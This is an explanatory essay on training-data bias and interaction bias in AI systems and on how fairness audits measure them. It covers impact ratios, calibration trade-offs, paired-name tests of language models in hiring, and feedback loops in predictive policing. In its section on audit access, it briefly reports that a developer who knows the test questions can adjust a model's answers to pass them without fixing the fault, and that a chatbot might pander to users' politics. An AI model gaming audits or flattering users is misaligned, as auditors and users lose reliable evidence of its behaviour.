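# Training-data bias and interaction bias in deployed AI systems, and what regular audits can detect

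## The two kinds of bias and how a fairness audit measures them

Algorithmic bias is a computer system's unequal treatment of groups of people. For example, a hiring program may pass over capable women, or a face recognition system may fail more often on dark skin. Most such systems now use machine learning rather than decision rules written by hand. Engineers have a program adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, called training data. The result is a model. In many products, the system keeps changing after release, because engineers retrain it on records of its use or because it stores facts about its users and draws on them later. Bias can therefore enter a system before or after release.

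Training-data bias is unequal treatment already present in a model at release, caused by how people selected, recorded or labelled its data. It is latent when nobody has noticed it. Suresh and Guttag (2019) give a hypothetical example in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. Her data included too few women, and the detector improves when she adds more pictures of them.

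Interaction bias is unequal treatment that arises or grows after release because of how people use the system and how it learns from, remembers or influences that use. For example, a job board that learns from clicks might at first show engineering vacancies to men and women equally often. If men happen to click a little more in the first weeks, the board starts showing the vacancies to fewer women. Women who never see a vacancy cannot click on it, so they appear even less interested in the next batch of records. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs affect the people or data that shape its later outputs.

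### Where the words come from

Google's teaching material did much to popularise the phrase "interaction bias". Quartz's *Google explains how artificial intelligence becomes biased against women and minorities* summarised a video in which the company named three kinds of bias. The first, interaction bias, occurs when users skew an algorithm by the way they interact with it. In Google's example, the company asked users to draw a shoe, they drew a man's shoe, and the system never learned that high heels are shoes too. The second, latent bias, is a wrong association between an idea and a group, such as "doctor" with men. The third, selection bias, comes from data that over-represent one population.

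Google News Initiative's *Bias in Machine Learning*, a lesson for journalists, uses the same three names but leaves the users out of the shoe example. In the lesson, a model fails on high heels because its dataset consists mostly of sneakers. It is hard to see how this skew differs from what the lesson calls selection bias.

*Fair Is Not the Default*, an essay by a Google designer, traces one case of bias to "Quick, Draw!", an online game whose players trained a model with their drawings. Most early players drew shoes that looked like sneakers, and as more people played, the model could not recognise any other kind. The team then looked for other drawings, and performance improved dramatically. The bias arose from how people used the game and then became part of the training data, so it can be called interaction bias or training-data bias, depending on the stage being examined. Google's term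 "latent" bias is also imprecise, since it covers associations that everybody has noticed.

Some statistical papers use "interaction bias" in a different sense. *Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) defines it as an error in measuring discrimination that occurs when two causes of an outcome, such as gender and political belief, have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

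### Older ways of sorting bias

Long before Google's video, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Preexisting bias is rooted in society's institutions and attitudes, technical bias comes from the limits and choices of engineering, and emergent bias appears only when real people use the finished system. The idea of interaction bias derives from emergent bias, which is broader. Emergent bias can arise when the population or its values change while the system stays exactly as designed, so it does not require the system to learn from users.

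Suresh and Guttag divide the matter by stages of production instead, and they find six sources of harm:

- Historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data. Only 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women in 2018, and an accurate image search for "CEO" would reproduce that.
- Representation bias comes from sampling too few examples of some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a much-used image collection, came from the United States, and 1% from China.
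- Measurement bias comes from proxies, as when developers use "arrested" to stand for "committed a crime".
- Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to populations that differ.
- Evaluation bias comes from testing on unrepresentative benchmarks.
- Deployment bias comes from people using or reading a system's output in inappropriate ways.

Suresh and Guttag object to the term "training data bias", which they consider overloaded. In their example, an engineer fixes a smile detector by collecting more examples of women. Her co-worker tries the same remedy on a model that rates job candidates, after seeing that it rarely favours women. It doesn't help, because his labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and collecting more of them only adds more of the same prejudice. The term covers both cases, so it doesn't indicate which repair will work.

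This complaint is fair and matters to anyone trying to fix a model, but an auditor first has to find out whether the gap existed at release. The coarse term is good enough for that, although a model can also be biased at release because of aggregation. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, which behaves differently across ethnic groups and sexes. A single model may therefore serve some patients badly even if the data represent everyone equally. Testing the released model would detect the gap but would not show whether the data or the modelling caused it.

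Deployment bias is a poor counterpart to interaction bias because it can occur before a system has learned anything from its users. For example, a judge can misread a risk score on the first day the system is used.

Mehrabi and colleagues list 23 types of bias, including "user interaction bias", which they trace to both the interface and users' own habits. It includes presentation bias, which arises because people can click only on what they see, and ranking bias, which arises because people assume the top results are the most relevant and click on them more. The survey is most useful here for arranging the types of bias around a loop between data, algorithm and user. A model's decisions produce outcomes, those outcomes become data, and the data train the next model. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore call the categories "intertwined" and think that each type cannot be assigned to either data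 or user interaction alone, as earlier authors had tried to do.

### A working test

If the two kinds of bias overlap, an audit needs a test to separate them. The auditor first measures how the company's released model treats the groups, with its parameters fixed and no memory of earlier users. Any gap in this frozen model is training-data bias, because the model has no user history. The auditor then measures the system on the same inputs after a period of use. A gap that appears only with accumulated use is interaction bias.

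Suppose the job board shows an engineering vacancy to 30% of men and 27% of women at release, and to 30% of men and 21% of women a year later. Three points of the nine-point gap were there at release. The other six may be interaction bias, but the second half of the test requires evidence that they would not have appeared without use. That evidence has to come from a comparison, such as a copy of the board that ran for the same year without learning from its users.

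When an owner retrains a model on its own users' clicks, the effect of the clicks moves into the parameters, so the gap remains even after an auditor freezes the retrained model and wipes its memory. The first half of the test alone would classify this as training-data bias, which is correct if the retrained model is considered a new product. Over the life of the system, however, the gap is interaction bias, because the original release did not have it and a copy retrained without the clicks would not have it either. The test therefore works only with the original release as its baseline. An auditor who arrives after the retraining and gets only the current model cannot tell the two kinds of bias apart. "Quick, Draw!" was a case of this sort.

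The two kinds of bias often act together. A ranking model with a small gap at release shows some items less often to one group. The clicks it collects have the same skew, and retraining on them widens the gap. This growth depends on both the initial gap and the clicks, and I doubt that any calculation could determine how much each contributed. By convention, the definitions count the gap at release as training-data bias and anything that use adds to it as interaction bias.

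Two things other than interaction bias can change the gap after release. The first is a change in the population. Suresh and Guttag distinguish the people whose data was used to develop a model from the people it is later used on, and note that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. The effect on a fairness measurement can be large. For example, suppose a hiring model passes 60% of applicants with experience and 20% of those without, regardless of sex. If three quarters of the men and three quarters of the women have experience, it passes 50% of each group. If only half of the women have experience the next year, the same model passes 40% of women and still passes 50% of men.

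The second is an update by the provider, who may replace the model with one built from different data for reasons unrelated to what users did. Fairness drift is a change over time in the gap between groups, whatever its cause. Finding the cause takes further work, such as a replay test, which runs an earlier version of the system on current inputs or the current version on earlier inputs.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

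A fairness audit measures how a system's outputs or errors differ between groups and compares the differences with a stated standard. The simplest kind needs only each person's result and group. The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable result. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

If a hiring system selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and the impact ratio for women is

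0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

The usual standard for this ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 American guidelines on how employers select staff. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, a selection rate "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate greater than four-fifths generally does not (EEOC, 2024). The rule does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.8. With one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold.

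The guidelines allow for the fact that one applicant can matter so much. A smaller difference may still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not be if it is based on small numbers. In the example, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about 15% of the time even if the system treated men and women identically, so most statisticians would not call the gap significant. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the ratio would still be 0.8, but chance would be very unlikely to produce the gap. An employer with a low ratio may still defend its procedure by validating it, which means showing that the procedure measures or predicts what the job requires.

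Under another provision, the agencies usually will not expect an employer to examine the separate steps of hiring if the whole selection process shows no adverse impact. An AI tool that handles only one step, such as screening, could therefore have a poor ratio that may go unexamined because later interviews make up the difference.

The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. National Law Review, a legal news site, reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, and that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not be affected. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change the arithmetic, and auditors outside employment law use the same threshold.

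In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis, Ferrara (2026) describes the standard practice as picking one metric, computing one number and comparing it with a fixed threshold. He argues that this gives false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. If a system selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6, which clearly fails, but the gap is only two people. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, even though the gap of 800 people is far more than chance would explain.

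Ferrara also objects that such a number cannot separate bias from the influence of legitimate factors. For example, the ratio for the hiring model that looks only at experience fell from 1.0 to 0.8 when the applicants changed. A model that marks women down for being women could produce the same 0.8, and an auditor who had only the two rates could not distinguish between the models.

### Error rates and calibration

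Selection rates don't measure whether the system was right. An auditor who also knows which people could do the job can calculate the true positive rate, which is the share of capable people the system selects, and the false positive rate, which is the share of incapable people it selects. In the standard terms, given by Mehrabi and colleagues, equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, and equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups. An audit reports the differences in these rates between groups.

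Calibration concerns scores, which many systems produce before anyone makes a yes-or-no decision. A score is calibrated by group if people with the same score turn out positive equally often in every group. A stricter version also requires the score to equal that frequency, so that in every group, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 turn out positive.

A system generally cannot have all of these properties when the groups' outcome rates differ, even though each sounds like something a fair system should have. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose that 50 of the men and 44 of the women can do the job. The system gives each person a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and both scores are calibrated in the strict sense. The high scorers are 50 men, 40 of them capable, and 40 women, 32 of them capable. The low scorers include another 10 capable men and 12 capable women. The table shows the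 results of selecting the high scorers, and then of trying to close one gap or another by adding low-scoring women at random. Each pair of figures gives men first.

| Whom the employer selects | Selection rate | Impact ratio | True positive rate | False positive rate | Capable share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 50% / 40% | 0.80 | 80% / 73% | 20% / 14% | 80% / 80% |
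| High scorers and 10 more women | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 80% / 77% | 20% / 29% | 80% / 68% |
| High scorers and 16 more women | 50% / 56% | 0.89 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 37% | 80% / 63% |

If the system selects only high scorers, a capable woman has a 73% chance of being selected and a capable man has an 80% chance, although the scores mean the same thing for both. Selecting ten more women equalises the overall selection rates but leaves capable women slightly less likely to be selected than capable men. Selecting sixteen more women instead of ten equalises the chances of capable people, but the system then selects incapable women at nearly twice the rate of incapable men, and it selects men less often than women overall.

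A cleverer model would not escape this unless it were perfect. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved the general result for scores, and the core of it is short. Let p be the share of a group that is positive, y the average score of its positive members and x the average score of its negative members. If the scores are calibrated in the strict sense, they average out to p over the whole group:

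p · y + (1 − p) · x = p, which gives x = (1 − y) · p / (1 − p).

Balance adds the requirement that x and y be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, so does p / (1 − p), and the equation can hold for both only if y is 1 and x is 0. The model would then have to give every positive person a score of 1 and every negative person a score of 0. A model that makes any errors can therefore meet both requirements only if the two groups have the same outcome rate.

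The best-known dispute over fairness measures concerned COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that an American defendant will offend again. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) recounts that its false positive rate was significantly higher for black people than for white people, meaning that it more often wrongly marked black people as high risk. Yet its scores were calibrated, in that they corresponded to the probability of reoffending regardless of skin colour. The critics, who had measured error rates, and the defenders, who had measured calibration, could both be right because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

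Calibration is measured against recorded outcomes, which may not match what people did. Mehrabi and colleagues point out that police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely and so make more arrests there. If arrests stand in for crimes, a score can be perfectly calibrated to the arrest records and still overstate how often one group offends. Error rates have the same weakness. In hiring they also have a more basic one, because an employer seldom learns whether the people it turned away could have done the job. Selection rates can be calculated without that information, which is probably a large part of why auditors of hiring tools rely on them.

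## Tests of training data and frozen models

An auditor can look for training-data bias in the data, in the model's errors, or in its answers to inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership. All three methods work before a system has any users. They can miss different biases, so a model that passes one test may fail another.

### Examining the data

The auditor first compares each group's share of the training records with its share of the people the system will be used on. If 5% of a clinic's training records come from Black patients but 30% of its future patients are Black, the model has had little data from which to learn how those patients differ from others. The comparison indicates which groups need the closest testing, but it does not prove bias.

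The auditor then finds out who made the records and how. Insurance claims, for example, record treatment that was billed, so untreated illnesses don't appear in them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that knowing an unrepresentative group produced the training data can suggest which social biases the model may have learned. They also cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and sexual material, some of it related to child abuse, which earlier users had overlooked.

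The last question is what the label represents. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it often stands in for something nobody measured, as the ratings of earlier job candidates did in Suresh and Guttag's example. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) describes how Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of its own résumé data. The tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women colleges, and the company eventually abandoned it.

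### The health program that predicted cost

The best-known case of a bad label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs covered about 200 million Americans a year. The program used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

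The researchers had the scores, the inputs and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function.

The cause was the label the program predicted, which was the cost of a patient's care. Its users took the prediction as a measure of need, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and children, and distrust of doctors. Whatever the reasons, a program that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

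The researchers ran a simulation to find out how many places depended on this. They replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is probably higher than any real program could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded only after the program had made its predictions. The researchers also trained new models in the ordinary way and tested them on patients whose records they had kept out of training. Changing the predicted label from cost to chronic conditions still nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

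Standard audits would have missed all this. Black patients made up about 12% of the records and 17.7% of the automatic selections, so the selection rates were roughly 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for White patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the program disadvantaged White patients.

Checking the scores against costs would not have helped either. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the scores were nearly calibrated by race. Checking error rates has the same problem. Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 patients in each group are seriously ill, that only seriously ill patients have high costs, and that a model predicts high costs perfectly.

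| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 40 | 40 |
| High costs, and so selected | 30 | 20 |
| True positive rate, with high cost as the label | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, with serious illness as the label | 75% | 50% |

The model makes no errors in either group when the label is cost, but with illness as the label, it misses half of the Black patients and a quarter of the White patients who need help. An auditor can discover this only with a second measure of the outcome, which the company's own test data may not contain.

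*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the program as "competently predicting the wrong thing". The paper calls for audits to name who chose a system's objective, which alternatives they considered, and why they thought the proxy represented the real goal. Asking those questions about this program would have revealed the problem.

These tests would also have led to a fairly simple fix. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, it kept the same data and training process but changed the label to a mixture of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

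### Error rates on held-out data

Before training, engineers set aside some of the records, often a fifth or a third, to measure the model's errors. The auditor runs the frozen model on these held-out records, compares its predictions with the recorded outcomes, and calculates the true and false positive rates for each group. This works well for tasks like smile detection, where anyone can check the right answer by looking at the picture.

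The auditor needs enough people in each group. Suppose a model recognises about 80% of capable applicants. With 50 capable men and 50 capable women in the test data, the difference between their true positive rates has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.08,

so the gap has to reach about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 5,000 of each, a gap of 1.6 points is enough. Ferrara proposes that auditors work out the smallest disparity they could detect in each group, and he calls the range below it a "no-power zone". A finding of no bias in that range means very little.

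The result also depends on whom the auditor tests. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that many audits use the population in the training data. The paper criticises a report by the auditing firm ORCAA that found no bias in a hiring assessment but gave no details of the dataset. The trade article *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* warns that averages over many jobs can also hide gaps in individual positions.

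A deeper problem is that held-out records usually come from the same source as the training data, so their labels have the same bias. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with data from a field experiment in which economists had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Some applicants were around 30 and others around 50 or 65. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the older ones. Because the economists had designed the résumés to be comparable in skill and experience, the callback rates should have been equal.

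Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers' decisions. They applied a common remedy for bias, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Then they let each model select its top 16% of applicants and compared false positive rates, the share of applicants without a recorded callback whom the model selected. One type of model, a random forest, seemed to have overcorrected, with a rate about 3 percentage points higher for older applicants.

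The researchers then corrected the test labels. They estimated how much being young had raised each applicant's chance of a callback. Where age had most likely decided the outcome, they reassigned callbacks from younger applicants to older ones until both groups had the same callback rate. Measured against the corrected labels, the same random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points. A neural network favoured them by 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10.

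A hypothetical example from the paper shows how correcting labels can have such a large effect. It starts with 100 younger and 100 older applicants who got no callbacks. A model selects 30 of the younger applicants and 20 of the older ones, so the groups' false positive rates differ by 10 points. Another 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. Correcting their labels raises the younger group's false positive rate to 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. Of the 100 older applicants, 20 deserved callbacks, and the model selected 15 of those. Correcting their labels lowers the older group's rate to 5 out of 80, or 6.25%. The gap for the same model is now about 31 points.

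The size of the real gap is uncertain. The corrections are estimates, because nobody knows which individual callbacks depended on age. The models also performed poorly, with the neural network scoring about 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But the experiment shows that biased test labels can hide a disparity and even reverse its apparent direction. Most employers could not make this correction, because real applicants differ in ability as well as age.

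### Paired-input tests

The paired-input test does not use labels. It comes from field experiments like Sariola and colleagues', in which researchers send employers matched applications and count the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two of the most influential of these experiments. In Boston and Chicago in the early 2000s, applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

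An auditor can test a model by writing a résumé and making a copy in which only the name differs. The model judges each version separately, and the auditor repeats this across many jobs and names. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the applicant deserves an interview, because two résumés that differ only in name deserve the same answer. This is why *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls such audits the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination. It adds that they are expensive, since somebody has to write dozens of résumés for each family of jobs and repeat the exercise whenever the company retrains its model.

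Gao and colleagues ran the test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They asked each model to play a hiring manager and answer yes or no to 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American job postings. Only the pairs with different answers matter. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, there were 953 pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a yes and 443 in which only the Black-named applicant did. The gap in callback rates was therefore

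(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test, the usual check for paired answers, asks whether such an imbalance could be chance. Its statistic is

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186,

and if the model had treated the names alike, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap in either direction. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

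Gao and colleagues think that companies' adjustments to their models' behaviour after the main training may explain the reversal, but they did not test this, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend. Their results are better evidence of how sensitive the method is. If a model called back 50% of White-named applicants and 47.9% of Black-named ones, the impact ratio would be 0.96, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but a paired test of this size would easily detect the difference.

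In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) found no significant differences by race or sex. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, the same pain cases with patients of four races and both sexes. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models' pain ratings differed between patient groups by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker because the first of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. Responses varied far more between configurations than between patients within any one configuration. One configuration gave the same White male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another did so in 93%, so finding no bias in one configuration is weak evidence that another has none.

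### Objections to names and wording

The usual objection to these tests is that names are a poor signal of a group because they also suggest class, region and immigration status. When *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested two models on names with no résumé attached, one model judged Hispanic names to belong to foreign-born people in 70% of ratings and the other did so in 100%. For Black and White names, the figure was at most 10%. A gap for Hispanic names could therefore reflect a response to race or to assumed immigration status. Using other signals would not remove this ambiguity, since *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group produced different average results.

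Wording also affects audit results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while switching from rating applicants to ranking them affected the results as much as changing the names did. An audit can also easily create a gap by putting different names on different applications. In one part of the experiment, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with White names 3.39 because of which applications happened to carry which names. In the main part, where every application appeared with every kind of name, both averaged 3.18.

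Better test design can solve much of this. Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group, so that the effect of one name is not mistaken for the effect of the group. They also recommend submitting identical inputs repeatedly to measure how often a model's answer changes anyway. They cite an audit in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of exact repeats. If changing the patient's race alters the answer no more often than that, the auditor has not found bias.

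Audits that vary applicants' names can still be useful even though names suggest more than race. A screening system in use receives real names with all their associations. If it marks down Hispanic names because they suggest immigration, Hispanic applicants still lose interviews, and the auditor can report that loss without claiming to know whether race caused it. The objection about wording is harder to answer because a result applies only to the instructions that produced it, so an auditor should test the instructions and output format that the employer uses, and repeat the test when they change.

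Tests that change only the name on a résumé may also understate bias. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) notes that authentic résumés may differ in language and style between groups, and these tests leave out those differences.

### Neutral because it cannot judge

A program that gives every applicant 90 out of 100 would pass every paired-input test but be useless. In 2025, Webster audited résumé screening by the free versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, looking for milder forms of this problem. He submitted three résumés under 18 names and with the name removed. For the two better-qualified applicants, the fast version of Grok gave the same average score to every group of names and to the résumé without a name.

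Webster then tested whether the chatbots could tell a suitable applicant from an unsuitable one. For a job in human resources, the fast version of ChatGPT gave 83 to the human resources manager, 61 to a manager from a bank's call centre and 24 to a finance manager. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. He also wrote two résumés for a finance director's job, both for applicants who had worked only in the service industry. One was full of finance terms used nonsensically, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave that résumé 92 and the plain version 15.

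Grok responded somewhat to the text it was given, as the 15 shows, but more to vocabulary than to relevant experience, so its equal treatment of names is weak evidence of fairness. Webster concludes that auditors should test competence alongside bias, and his mismatched résumés are an easy way to do it. The audit covered only three office jobs and consumer chatbots from 2025, so its scores don't indicate how current models or specialised hiring products would perform.

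### What each level of access permits

The choice of test often depends on how much access the owner gives the auditor. An auditor with what Casper and colleagues call black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal activity, and what they call outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation and details of use. Many fairness audits fall between these categories because the auditor has records of real outputs and each person's group but no access to the model.

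| What the auditor has | What it permits | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Paired-input tests and competence tests | Selection and error rates among real users |
| Outputs with group data | Selection rates, plus error rates if outcomes are included | Usually, the cause of a gap |
| Training data and parameters | Data audits, retraining with another label, study of the model's internal workings | Effects of use after release |

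Queries alone would not have revealed the health program's bias. The program did not take race as an input, so changing a patient's race could not have changed the score. The researchers found the cause because they knew what the program was predicting and could compare its scores with health records.

Auditors with outputs and group data can learn a little more if they also have each person's details. Ferrara's test for rankings first removes the part of the ranking that legitimate features, such as education, can explain, then checks whether group membership is associated with the rest.

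Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every input. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can look for stronger evidence. In their example, if a second program cannot tell from a chatbot's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be pandering to the user's politics. The same method could be tried with names, although Casper and colleagues concede that such tools are still imperfect.

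*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of queries, which provide concrete evidence about the system under audit, work on any type of model, and are easy to repeat. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and does not settle when an auditor needs more. The two positions are compatible. A paired-input test gives good evidence that a hiring model reacts to names, but an auditor needs the training data to find out why, or whether the label is wrong.

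Developers worry that wider access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors either run their analyses remotely, without receiving the parameters, or work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Testing without a user history

Even with complete access to a model at release, an auditor could not detect interaction bias. Webster opened a new chat for every résumé and told the chatbot to ignore any recent conversations. Gao and colleagues gave each model one job posting and one applicant at a time. These precautions are right for measuring training-data bias, because earlier conversations could affect the scores. But if a manager has discussed applicants with the same chatbot for months, it may have stored information from those conversations in its long-term memory. Her chatbot could then treat the same résumés differently from the chatbot in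 the audit.

Data audits and held-out records have the same limit because both describe people and decisions from before release. If one copy of the job board described earlier were set to learn from clicks after release and another were not, the two would get identical results on all three tests at release.

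## Mathematical models of feedback between a system and its users

Once in use, the two copies of the job board will probably start to treat people differently, but it is hard to predict by how much or in which direction. Researchers have studied such questions with mathematical models that leave out most of a real system, so that they can follow the effects of one kind of feedback exactly.

### Patrols and the crimes they find

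Predictive policing programs use records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes enter the records that guide later patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this loop with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory.

Suppose a town has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area matching its colour and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. An area's chance of a patrol therefore equals its share of the recorded crimes.

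Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either area, but the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, perhaps because the police used to watch A more closely. Ensign and colleagues take the right share of patrols to be the area's share of crime, which here is 50%. The next ball is for A with probability 0.6 and for B with probability 0.4, so A's expected share after that ball is

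0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.60.

The same calculation applies after every later ball, so the expected share stays at 60%. In any one town, the share drifts and then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. If the town starts with 60 and 40 balls, the final share will usually be within ten points of 60%. If it starts with 6 and 4, the final share could easily be 40% or 80%, because the first few finds make up so much of the record.

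An officer who chose areas by tossing a coin would find about as many crimes in A as in B, and A's share of the records would slowly approach 50%. In this example, the feedback prevents new data from correcting an existing error. A's expected share of patrols is 60% at release and 60% a year later, so an auditor who compared the two dates would see no effect from feedback.

A small difference in crime rates changes the result. If the officer finds a crime on 11% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, A's correct share of patrols is 11/21, or about 52%. But out of 1,000 patrols, 600 go to A and find 66 crimes, while 400 go to B and find 40. A therefore accounts for 66/106, or 62%, of the new records. This raises A's share of all records above 60%, so A gets more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol, however small the difference.

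The model can take a very long time to approach its eventual outcome. If a and b are the numbers of balls for the two areas, then, ignoring chance, a/b grows in proportion to a^(1/11). For A's share to rise from 60% to 70%, its count has to grow from 60 balls to about 7,700. That would take about 280 years at one patrol a day, or almost three years at a hundred a day, and longer if the police started with more records. With rates this close, the feedback in practice preserves the bias in the original data, and the growth in that bias would be hard to notice in an annual audit.

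Larger differences in crime rates and discarding old records both speed this up. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed each ball from the urn with a probability of 1% per round. The first area's right share of patrols was 56.7%, but within the 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending every patrol there.

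Calls from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. If the police give equal weight to calls and to crimes found on patrol, the formula in the paper puts the first Oakland area's long-run share at about 60%, much closer to 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported less crime got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true crime rates.

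### Giving less weight to expected finds

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback by discarding more of the crime records from places where patrols were likely to go. The police keep a record from A with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and vice versa. In the example with equal crime rates, 1,000 patrols find 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Keeping 40% of A's records and 60% of B's leaves 24 from each area, so new records now move A's share of the urn towards 50%.

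The method works for other rates too. If p is A's share of patrols and the crime rates are c for A and d for B, the expected numbers of records kept per patrol are

p · c · (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) · d · p for B.

Both contain the factor p(1 − p), which cancels when the police compare the areas, leaving the ratio of c to d. The police could instead keep every record and weight each one by the inverse of the patrol probability, as survey statisticians do when they sample some people more heavily than others.

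In simulations, this correction brought the urn close to the right shares. It also improved the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although they still fluctuated a good deal. The correction was applied to the records PredPol received, so the program itself did not have to change.

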